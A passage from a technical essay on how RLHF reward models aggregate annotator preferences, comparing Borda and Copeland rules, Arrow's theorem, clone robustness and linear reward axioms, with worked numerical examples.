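The fit does recover the order of average utilities if hidden context acts like random noise that has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses. That may describe careless clicking, but it doesn't describe the Pell Grant case, where the variation is concentrated on one kind of answer. The fit can get this order wrong even when the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. In the running example, suppose the majority values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 5.5, 1.45 and 0.45, in the same order as the majorities, but the fit still puts B first.

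Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain the difference using percentiles. A response's Borda score is its percentile in each person's ranking of all responses, averaged across people. The rule therefore gives little weight to extreme utilities, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of people with extreme views.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single reward for each response with a distribution of possible values. In the simpler of two versions, the model outputs a mean μ(y) and a standard deviation s(y), and the loss for a comparison is

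$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y^+)-\mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{s(y^+)^2+s(y^-)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s(y) signals that people's judgements of y depend heavily on something the model can't observe. The other version learns probabilities for a fixed list of values.

They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. Training on the harmlessness data reduced this to 4%, but the model was then no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both gave 25%. The distributional models detected the mixture without being given information about it. The text of the responses explained a smaller share of the variation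 on the combined data (0.53) than on the separate parts (0.89 and 0.77). In the version with fixed values, the corresponding shares were 0.41, 0.63 and 0.53.

The two reward models that learned distributions were safer than the standard model when they ranked responses by the 1st percentile of each distribution, but not when they ranked them by the mean. With the mean, they preferred the harmful answer for 31% and 32% of the prompts, slightly more than the standard model did. Using the 1st percentile lowered those figures to 20% and 13%, with little or no loss of helpfulness accuracy. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

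Ranking by a low percentile is another aggregation rule, and a cautious one. In the running example, the mean-and-deviation model can match the win rates arbitrarily closely if A has a wide distribution, B and C have very narrow ones, and A's mean is above B's by about an eighth of A's standard deviation. Ranking by the mean then favours A, and ranking by the bottom 1% favours B. The method correctly identifies A as the divisive answer, but someone still has to decide how to rank a divisive answer.

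### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

The theorem shows why majority labels produce the Copeland rule. These labels turn every win rate in the loss into 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of majority contests it wins. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training to computing Copeland winners. This appears to contradict other work in the literature, but it is accurate for majority labels, though not for raw votes.

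Majority labels have no finite Bradley-Terry fit when the majorities form a ranking, which is when the majority's wishes are clearest. A finite fit exists only if no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest, and the top response in a ranking wins all of its comparisons. In the running example, the labels put A over B, A over C and B over C. As with any unanimous pair, a larger gap always fits better, so A's lead over B and B's lead over C both grow without limit. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008), which applies Zermelo's method to elections, also notes that the likelihood need not reach a maximum. The raw votes in the running example do have a finite fit because, although B always beats C, C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B.

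Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. The penalty adds an increasing function of r(y) to the right side of the equation above, so it preserves the order if annotators compare all pairs equally often. Stopping training early also preserves the order if all the rewards start equal and the steps are small, because whenever two rewards are equal, the gradient pushes the one with the higher score above the other.

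The sizes of the rewards depend on λ. Adding the penalty to the summed loss over the three majority labels gives A a reward of 1.8, 3.4 or 5.2 for λ = 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, with B at 0 and C as far below B as A is above it. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the policy then chooses A 83%, 97% or 99.5% of the time. A 51% majority and a 99% majority would produce the same figures, because the labels don't record the size of the majority.

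### When standard training follows the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it violates so many voting axioms. Their explanation starts from the cost of annotation, which usually limits each comparison to one annotator. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label, with different people possibly labelling different pairs. Under this assumption, they prove that reward modelling satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. The reason is simple: a single vote is its own majority, so the raw data are already majority labels and the Borda and Copeland rules coincide. (As above, the theorem needs a small penalty to be taken literally.)

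The theorem's "majority" is therefore one person's answer, which makes the result much weaker than it sounds. Suppose three annotators drawn at random from the running example's population label one pair each. The fit puts A first only if A wins both its comparisons, which has a probability of 0.55², or 30%. It puts B first 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three get the same reward. Xiao and colleagues use a cycle like this to show that unanimity fails under their assumption, and it does fail here, because the whole population prefers B to C but the two get equal rewards. If one annotator labelled all three pairs, A would still come first only 55% of the time, which is the chance of picking an annotator from the majority.

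Even when each comparison has only one label, a reward model that generalises pools labels across prompts. If thousands of prompts each offer a choice between a short answer, a long one and a clumsily formatted long one, and the network learns the same three rewards for all of them, the individual labels pool into win rates of 0.55, 0.55 and 1, and the fit again follows the Borda rule. The amount of pooling depends on how similarly the network treats different prompts, but some is inevitable because a reward model is useful only if it generalises.

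The rest of the assumption holds in some datasets. For InstructGPT, one annotator ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields a label for every pair. The reward model is then faithful to that annotator's ranking. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair, so the assumption fails unless developers merge the votes first. It also fails if annotators compare only some of the pairs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises the result as requiring a single evaluator per comparison, but omits the condition that every pair be compared. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets.

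For data with several annotators per pair, they propose a modified loss that makes the majority rule deliberate. It includes one term for each pair, in favour of the response that more than half of the annotators prefer:

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y \text{ over } z) > \tfrac12\big]\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

If every annotator has a full ranking, this Copeland version of RLHF satisfies unanimity and both majority properties, and it ranks a response first whenever more than half of the annotators do. The proof again assumes that each response has its own reward, and the guarantees weaken when responses share parameters.

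The main limitation Xiao and colleagues acknowledge is the need for many more annotators and much more data. In the running example, five annotators would correctly identify a 55% majority only 59% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 270 annotators for that one pair. Pairs with lopsided majorities need far fewer annotators, but the choice of rule matters less for them.

### Compromise or majority

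Whether the Borda order is a defect depends on what one wants from a collective answer. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability. It tends to choose responses that most people find tolerable and to rank polarising ones lower. This is attractive for a model that gives everyone the same answer. In the running example, Borda selects B, which nobody ranks last. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the rule also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to it, so y's average win rate must be higher than z's.

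Critics often complain that such a rule rewards blandness, because an answer that nobody minds can beat one that many people love. Majoritarians also object that it can overrule most voters. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people choose a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the favourite of three of them, yet red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. In this old dispute, *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against Donald Saari, whose case for Borda it describes as arguably the most vigorous and systematic yet made.

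Much of the disagreement in that example is about whether green should affect the choice between red and blue. With only red and blue on offer, blue would win by three votes to two. A defender of Borda can reply that green provides information. The two people who prefer red rank blue below even green, which suggests that they strongly dislike blue, while the other three rank red second. This is sometimes good evidence, but it depends on which other responses are on the list, and a language model can produce any number of them, including clones of one answer. As the percentile formula shows, Borda also treats each step down a person's ranking as an equal loss, and the comparisons cannot confirm that the steps are equal.

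Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that counting positions also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the running example, A would overtake B if slightly more than 35% of the population, or about two thirds of the majority, claimed to prefer C to B. Under majority labels, A already wins, so they would have no need to misreport.

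## Independence from irrelevant and duplicate responses

If annotators in the running example see only A and B, A wins the Borda count with 55% of the vote. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, makes B the winner. Three conditions rule out such effects. They are easy to confuse because two of them are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

### Three kinds of independence

Arrow's condition requires that a rule's collective ranking of two responses depend only on how each voter ranks those two. It applies when the list of responses stays the same and only opinions about other responses change. Suppose the minority in the running example moved C to last place, ranking B over A over C. No voter's ranking of A against B has changed, but A's average win rate rises from 55% to 77.5% while B's stays at 72.5%. The Borda rule now puts A first instead of B, so it violates Arrow's condition.

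Luce's condition, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options from a menu to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this when it is extended to larger menus, where it gives each option a probability proportional to exp(r). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why the assumption fails for text. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, adding "feline" to a menu of "dog" and "cat" should not affect the share choosing "dog", but under the model that share falls from a half to a third. The population in the running example also violates the condition, because people choose A and C in the ratio 55 to 45 when offered only those two, but 55% choose A and nobody chooses C when offered all three.

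Independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, limits how adding or removing duplicates can change the result. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines it for pairs, where two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Removing one of them must not change whether any other candidate wins, and the remaining clone must win exactly when one of the pair won before. In the running example, B and C are clones, and removing C changes the Borda winner from B to A, so the Borda rule fails this test as well.

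Instant runoff and ranked pairs both satisfy independence of clones. The Copeland rule, which majority labels produce, chooses A with or without C but violates independence of clones in other cases. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie. Adding a clone that everyone ranks just below B gives A and B two wins each but leaves C with one, so C is no longer tied for first.

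### Arrow's theorem and trained models

Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that turns every possible profile of rankings into a collective ranking, given a finite number of voters and at least three alternatives. If such a rule satisfies both unanimity and Arrow's condition, one voter is a dictator, meaning that for every pair of alternatives x and y and every profile, the rule ranks x above y whenever that voter does. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents this as a characterisation, in which dictatorships are the only rules with both properties when there are more than two alternatives.

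A reward model meets most of the premises of Arrow's theorem. It scores every response, so it always produces a ranking. Any method that uses only pooled win rates also rules out a dictator, because swapping two annotators' answers changes nothing. Such a method must violate either unanimity or Arrow's independence, unless it works only for some profiles. The idealised Bradley-Terry fit satisfies unanimity but violates independence. Conitzer and colleagues cite a similar theorem for rules that return only a winner or a set of acceptable alternatives instead of a ranking.

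Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule meets all of its conditions, which leaves developers to decide which one to drop. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, infers from it that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically, but the theorem isn't about uniqueness. Mishra's stronger claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, rests on Amartya Sen's proof that no rule can respect unanimity on every profile and also give each of two people the final say over some pair of options, such as the colour of their own walls.

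Mishra's illustration uses three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One annotator ranks them 3, 1, 2 and has the final say between 1 and 3. The other ranks them 2, 3, 1 and has the final say between 2 and 3. These preferences don't conflict in Sen's sense, because the collective ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the only preference the annotators share, for 3 over 1. They would conflict if the second annotator ranked the statements 1, 2, 3. Even then, the theorem would show only that no rule can guarantee such rights for every population. This doesn't imply Mishra's conclusion that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose their voting rules is sensible with or without the theorem.

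*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows that standard RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and proposes choosing a lottery over responses instead of a ranking, which is one way around Arrow's theorem. Picking an annotator at random and returning that person's favourite answer would give A 55% of the time and B 45%, with or without C, and no annotator would be a dictator. Sampling answers from a model trained with standard RLHF doesn't solve the problem, because the reward model has already ranked the responses and a low τ puts nearly all the probability on the top one.

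Another reply is that real preferences may not take every possible form. Suppose the responses lie on a line, for instance from short to long, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed that majority voting then yields a consistent ranking, and Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that such preferences therefore cannot produce the classic majority cycle. The running example fits this pattern, with B in the middle. The problem also disappears if win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because the reward gap between two responses then depends only on their win rate against each other. But neither condition is guaranteed to hold for every prompt. The first fails, for example, when there are three responses and each is somebody's last choice.

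### Maskin's weaker condition

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) rejects Arrow's condition as too strict because it prevents a rule from accounting for how strongly people feel. Maskin's replacement, as described in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024), lets the ranking of two candidates also depend on how many others each voter places between them. The Borda rule meets this weaker condition. In the running example, the minority puts C between B and A, so its preference for B over A counts as two steps, while the majority's preference for A over B counts as one. B wins by 2 × 0.45 = 0.90 to 0.55. Without C, both preferences count as one step and A wins.

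The Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies Maskin's condition together with several other axioms that most voting rules satisfy. The original proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters by adding an axiom against oversensitivity to small changes in preferences. The result is more fragile with only three candidates, for which Gendler constructs rules that meet Maskin's condition and other sensible criteria but are far from Borda. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) weakens Arrow's condition in a different way and arrives at Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and would choose A in the running example.

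Maskin argues that the weaker condition still rules out vote-splitting, in which a candidate loses because a similar one takes away support. It allows the opposite effect, in which C helps B by being ranked between B and A. The number of steps between A and B in a ranking also depends on which responses the developers sampled. With twenty paraphrases of C on the list, a minority member's preference for B over A would count 21 times as much as a majority member's preference for A over B, even though nobody's preference has become stronger.

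### Near-duplicates in generated text

Halpern and colleagues explain that such lists are likely because a model's samples for one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each in many wordings, orders and lengths. The number of variants of an answer reflects sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences. Too many copies can distort the result in either direction. In the running example, B leads only if C makes up more than 10% of the sampled responses. In a list with nine paraphrases of A and one each of B and C, C would fall below that threshold and A would come first. Developers can merge exact copies, but to merge paraphrases they must decide how similar two responses have to be to count as the same.

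Voting rules that are unaffected by exact clones can still be affected by approximate ones. Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who fail to rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and the related Schulze rule can all change their winner when an approximate clone is removed, however small that share is. According to Halpern and colleagues, maximal lotteries are also unaffected by exact clones but not by approximate ones. But in data from Scottish elections, skating competitions and mini-jury deliberations, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely it was that removing one would change the outcome.

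Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, measure similarity between the responses themselves. Each response has a vector of features, such as a text embedding, and near-duplicates are responses whose vectors are close. Let r be the rewards fitted to a list M, and r′ the rewards after adding a response y′. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever y′ lies within ε of some y in M,

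$$|r'(y)-r'(y')|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z)-r(z)|\le\delta \;\text{ for every } z \text{ in } M.$$

The definition assumes that the data reproduce the population's win rates exactly, so there is no sampling error. The value of ε may depend on the list. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition with one ε for all lists, which is a stronger condition than the proof below establishes.

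The standard fit violates independence even when the added response y′ is an exact copy of an existing one. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% and C beats A 55%. If each response is counted as tying with itself, A has the highest average win rate, 53% to B's 50%. Adding a copy of C gives more weight to comparisons with C, which B wins 64% of the time and A wins 45%, so B now has the highest average, 53.5% to A's 51%.

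### Weighting responses by distance

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives each response y a weight w(y), the share of the whole response space S that lies closer to y than to any other response on the list. The weights add up to one, and they enter the loss as follows:

$$L_w(r)=-\sum_{y\ne z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \text{ over } z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2 .$$

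For example, let S be a unit square with responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), which have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9,1) reduces the weight of the response at (1,1) to 0.025, while the new response gets 0.395. The weights of the responses at (0,0) and (1,0) fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. The closer the new response is to (1,1), the less weight these two lose.

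The weights replace the sampling distribution d in the Borda theorem, so the fit ranks responses by their weighted average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes at most in proportion to the distance between responses and annotators answer with Bradley-Terry noise. They compare the losses before and after adding an approximate clone and bound the change in rewards by a constant times √ε. With equal weights, the method reduces to the standard one.

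The guarantee doesn't cover the running example. B and C are clones in Tideman's sense, but everyone prefers B to C, which cannot happen under Bradley-Terry noise if their rewards are almost equal. Even if an embedding put B and C side by side, so that A had a weight of 0.5 and B and C had 0.25 each, B would still win, with a weighted average of 60% to A's 52.5%. The weights correct for the number of copies, but B still benefits from its unanimous win over C.

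The experiment used one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator. The largest group, 40%, preferred romance to art to food. Another 30% preferred food to romance to art, and the rest preferred art to food to romance. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons covered these three topics, and another added restaurants as a near-duplicate of food. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, whereas the weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards on both. Art overtook romance under the standard fit because 70% of the annotators preferred art to food but only 40% preferred romance to food, so adding food descriptions raised art's Borda score more than romance's. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that they built the clusters into the data and that ordinary answers to this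 prompt may be more balanced, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but does not show how often it matters.

The result also depends on the chosen distance and on S. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may have very similar embeddings even though people feel very differently about them. Rewards then change so sharply with distance that the guarantee covers only minute differences. A translation may be far from its original, in which case the method treats duplicates as separate answers. The experiment used a unit cube for S, and most of that cube may correspond to no sensible description of Paris. If the cube runs from 0 to 1 on each axis, flipping the sign of one embedding coordinate preserves every distance between responses but can change their weights. Romance also stayed on top with a second S closer to the observed responses, which is some reassurance. *Clone-Robust Weights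 in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) starts instead from general axioms for such weights (symmetry, continuity and resistance to clones) and gives a method for constructing them in Euclidean spaces, though developers would still have to choose the distance.

### Choosing from three or more responses

With pairwise comparisons, duplicate responses distort the result by changing which responses are compared with each other. When annotators pick the best of several responses, duplicates also split the vote. Xu and colleagues consider a population in which 60% like one kind of answer and 40% another, with no preference between answers of the same kind. Offered two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose each popular answer 30% of the time and the unpopular one 40%. A reward model that assumes Luce's condition then gives the unpopular answer a reward that is higher by log(4/3).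 Converting each choice into pairwise wins for the chosen response doesn't fix this, because each popular answer still loses to the unpopular one by 40 to 30.

Xu and colleagues derive the share of people who must prefer the popular kind of answer for it to get the higher reward. When annotators choose from three answers and a share ζ of the sampled answers are of the popular kind, their formula simplifies to (1 + ζ)/3. With ζ = 0.9, more than 63% of people must prefer the popular kind. The threshold rises as the model gets better at producing what most people like. With two answers per question, it is 50% for any ζ.

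The same reversal appeared in a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize, and simulated annotators chose GPT-4's informative answers over GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model correctly gave higher scores to GPT-4's answers, and its higher-scored answer matched the annotator's choice in about 70% of test cases. When trained on sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, it gave higher scores to GPT-3.5's answers, even though the annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

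Some methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning trains the policy to make the odds between any two responses match the odds that people choose one over the other. If there are 10 equivalent popular answers and N equivalent unpopular ones, and 60% of people prefer the popular kind, the policy gives the popular kind a total probability of 15/(15 + N), or 13% when N = 100. Xu and colleagues prove a similar failure for a related method, sequence likelihood calibration, and expect both methods to favour long answers because there are more ways to word them. Standard KL-regularised training avoids this particular problem. With the rewards held fixed, an answer's total probability depends on the total probability the reference policy gave its wordings, so splitting that total among more paraphrases has no effect.

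## Unanimity and majority when responses share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that every response has its own adjustable reward. A real reward model computes all rewards from one set of parameters because it has to generalise. Halpern and colleagues list three kinds of generalisation it needs: from judged responses to new ones, from curated prompts to new ones, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. Fitting a separate reward for each response respects unanimity, but a fit with shared parameters can rank a response below one that everybody likes less.

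### Linear social choice

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies this problem in a model called linear social choice. Each response y has a known feature vector x_y with d entries, and its reward is a weighted sum of them,

$$r_\theta(y)=\theta\cdot x_y ,$$

with the same weights θ for every response. This corresponds to a reward model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Each voter i also ranks responses by a weighted sum, v_i·x_y, so the reward could reproduce any single voter's ranking exactly.

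A ranking is feasible if some θ produces it. Suppose the reward model in the running example uses only length, and A, B and C have lengths 0, 1 and 0.9. A positive weight gives the ranking B, C, A and a negative one gives A, C, B. The other four rankings, including the majority's A, B, C, are not feasible. The best Bradley-Terry weight is about −0.10, so C gets a slightly higher reward than B even though everyone prefers B. Length leaves out the formatting that annotators care about. If formatting is added as a second feature, the three responses no longer lie on a line, so a linear reward can produce any reward gaps between them. The fit is then the same as with free rewards, with B first, then A, then C.

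That fit satisfies unanimity but violates pairwise majority consistency, which in this model requires a rule to return the majority ranking whenever that ranking is feasible. The Borda rule also violates pairwise majority consistency, so the violation doesn't come from sharing parameters.

With more responses, unanimity can fail as well, even if every voter's ranking is feasible. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves this for any linear fit that minimizes the sum of a loss ℓ(r(z) − r(y)) for each voter who prefers y to z. The loss must take some value below ℓ(0) and be either strictly convex, or convex and nondecreasing. The Bradley-Terry, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. For every such loss, some population of linear voters makes the fit violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The fit uses complete rankings from every voter, so missing data isn't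 the cause.

### Comparisons compete for reward gaps

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the cause with one voter and three responses. In numbers that fit their example, responses D, E and F have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the voter's weights are (0.5, 1), so the voter values D at 0.5, F at 0.05 and E at 0. If the reward weights θ must have length 1, the voter's weights scaled to that length rank all three responses correctly but do not minimise the Bradley-Terry loss.

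| The voter's preference | Loss with the voter's own weights | Loss with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| D over E | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| D over F | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| F over E | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

The best weights are about (0.998, 0.055), which give E a reward of 0 and F a reward of −0.09. D differs widely from E and F, mainly in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight there considerably widens the reward gaps between D and each of them. E and F are close together, so the penalty for reversing them is only 0.07. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on θ as a budget. Comparisons between distant responses, or in directions that occur often, have more influence on how this budget is allocated.

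Without the limit, this voter would cause no trouble, because scaling up the voter's own weights drives all three losses to zero. When voters disagree, however, the loss itself imposes a limit. If some people prefer y to z and others prefer z to y, a large gap between them in either direction produces a high loss. If the disputed comparisons span the feature space, every weight stays bounded.

The proof in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* relies on this effect. It starts with three responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them in that order and everyone else ranks them in reverse. All three pairs have the same win rate, so the Bradley-Terry fit spaces the rewards evenly, and the only weights that do this are of the form (g, 0). The second feature gets no weight at all, although the majority may care about it a great deal. The proof then adds a near-copy of each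 response. The copy of the third one might sit at (−0.01, 0.005). Majority voters with weights (0.25, 1) and minority voters with weights (−1, 0) both prefer it to the original, but it scores lower because it has less of the first feature. (The majority weights printed in the paper, (1, 1), would not prefer the copy. The ones used here repair the slip.)

The violation in this construction is small. With a 60% majority, g is about 0.27, so the copy's reward is about 0.003 too low. Even at τ = 0.1, the policy makes the original only 3% more likely than the copy. The theorem proves that violations exist but doesn't show that they are large or common.

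Unanimous preferences are also rare in a large pool of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the model to training on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, treating each principle as a voter. Violating unanimity in this setting could give a response a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that even when voters are linear, polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still violate both properties. In their construction, each response has two features. Two thirds of the voters care only about the first, and one third only about the second. The responses form a sequence along which the first feature rises and the second falls faster, so the two groups disagree about every pair. The best-fitting rewards follow the majority and rise along the sequence. The responses are numerous enough, and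 suitably placed, that only one polynomial of the given degree reproduces those rewards, namely minus the sum of the two features. The construction then adds a near-copy of one response with slightly more of both features. Every voter prefers the copy to the original, but the fitted reward ranks it lower.

This construction requires d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, or 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy give a similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable bound on their parameters, but they prove only that unanimity fails in that case. A network of width 10 requires 1,683 responses. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers.

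The proofs of these theorems fix the reward class first and then build a dataset that produces a violation. A higher-degree polynomial could fit the same dataset without the violation, and a class flexible enough to give every listed response its own reward always respects unanimity. So the theorems rule out a guarantee for any fixed model of these kinds, but a larger model may still have fewer violations on a given dataset. They don't show how often a large reward model is too inflexible, which is an empirical question.

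### Spreading comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy also try changing the data. In the linear model, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The direction of this difference determines which voters prefer which response, and its length determines how much the comparison can affect the loss. They also strengthen unanimity to cover responses outside the dataset by requiring the reward to rise in any direction in feature space that every voter prefers.

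A linear fit provably respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, and at least two voters' weights point in different directions. The loss must also be convex, never decreasing, bounded below and smooth with a positive slope at zero. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions. The proof is geometric and uses the fact that, with uniform data, turning the fitted weights θ towards a voter's weights always lowers that voter's loss. If θ violated a unanimous preference, it could be turned closer to every voter's weights at once, which would lower the total loss, so θ couldn't have been the minimum.

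The result also holds if lengths vary within a fixed bound, as long as they vary in the same way for every direction and voter. If difference vectors are longer in some directions, unanimity can fail even when the directions are uniform. Developers can fix this by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. Uneven directions are harder to correct and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Covering every direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions would take a vast number of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave the question of how many to future work.

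Pairwise majority consistency still fails with uniform data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits Hollender and Kraiczy with restoring both properties by reweighting the loss, but the November 2026 version of their paper proves that reweighting does not restore majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that the property is desirable in this setting. If some voters have one set of weights and the rest have another, it requires the reward to adopt the first set when 51% of voters have it and the second when only 49% do. For many purposes, a reward that moves gradually from one set to the other would be better.

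### Enforcing the properties directly

The majority-based loss of Xiao and colleagues satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency when each response's reward can be set independently. In the linear model, it still satisfies pairwise majority consistency but can violate unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity for some population. For some populations, no feasible ranking agrees with every majority, so the rule has to reverse at least one. The proof constructs a case where, for any feasible ranking, another population has the same majorities but is unanimous on a pair that the ranking reverses. The rule returns the same ranking for that population, because it uses only the majorities, and so violates unanimity.

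The paper's own rule therefore uses unanimous preferences as well as majorities. It considers only feasible rankings that respect every unanimous preference. At least one such ranking always exists, because each voter's own ranking qualifies. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, the rule chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills second place in the same way, given the first, and continues down the list. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if more than half of the voters do, and a response in first place stays there if a voter moves it up. Computing the ranking requires solving on the order of m² small linear programs for m responses.

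The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters. When restricted to feasible rankings, it keeps separability but loses unanimity. Separability means that if two groups of voters would each choose the same ranking, so would their union. Adding unanimity as a constraint makes the rule lose separability. The Copeland-based rule isn't separable either. It also specifies only a ranking, not the sizes of the reward gaps, which affect the policy.

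The rule's guarantees also depend on every voter being linear, and the majority voters in the running example are not linear when the reward model uses only length as a feature. Only a positive weight on length ranks B above C, as every voter does, so the rule returns B, C, A and puts A, the favourite of 55% of the population, last.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They give each response an individual correction s_y, called slack, in addition to its linear reward, and look for the smallest total slack that satisfies the properties:

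$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\;\sum_y |s_y| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot(x_y-x_z)+s_y-s_z\;\ge\;\eta$$

for every pair in which a majority prefers y to z, with each weight in θ between −1 and 1. The margin η is the smallest reward gap that counts as a preference. If the majorities form cycles, the method first drops enough majority preferences to break them, but never a unanimous one. This linear program always has a solution. With length as the only feature in the running example, the solution gives length a weight of −η and lowers C's reward by a further 1.1η, so A, B and C get rewards of 0, −η and −2η.

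Slack is defined only for listed responses, so a developer who needs to score new ones can deploy only θ, which in this example puts C above B again. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the objective for every pair that θ alone fails to separate by η. The penalty reduces violations by the deployed reward but can't rule them out. The program treats unanimous preferences like any other majority preferences. When there are no cycles, θ therefore depends only on the directions of the majorities, and the impossibility result above applies to it.

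Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on rankings from a deliberation experiment in which each person in a group of five ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 questions and represented each of the 2,000 statements by 768 features. A linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51% of the majority and unanimous preferences, while the method with the penalty reversed 1.39%. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or more than 90% of the violations, though the paper reports it as a 16.12% reduction.

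Much of that difference arises because the Bradley-Terry fit isn't designed to follow majorities, so counting reversed majorities puts it at a disadvantage. Counting reversed unanimous preferences is fairer, and that rate fell from 2.24% to 0.44%. The 2.24% rate, about one unanimous preference in 45 in groups of five, is also some evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice. Both methods seem to have been scored on the pairs they were fitted to, with 768 weights for at most 3,000 pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how either would perform on new responses.

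### What richer features reveal

Adding formatting to the features solved the problem in the length-only example, which suggests that developers should use the richest features they can. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that this also has a cost. It allows the reward to be any function of a response's features φ(y), so two responses with the same features must get the same reward. Let P_φ(y over z) be the average win rate over all pairs with the same features as y and z. This is the win rate as it appears through the features. The excess loss, or the loss beyond that of predicting every win rate exactly, then splits into two parts:

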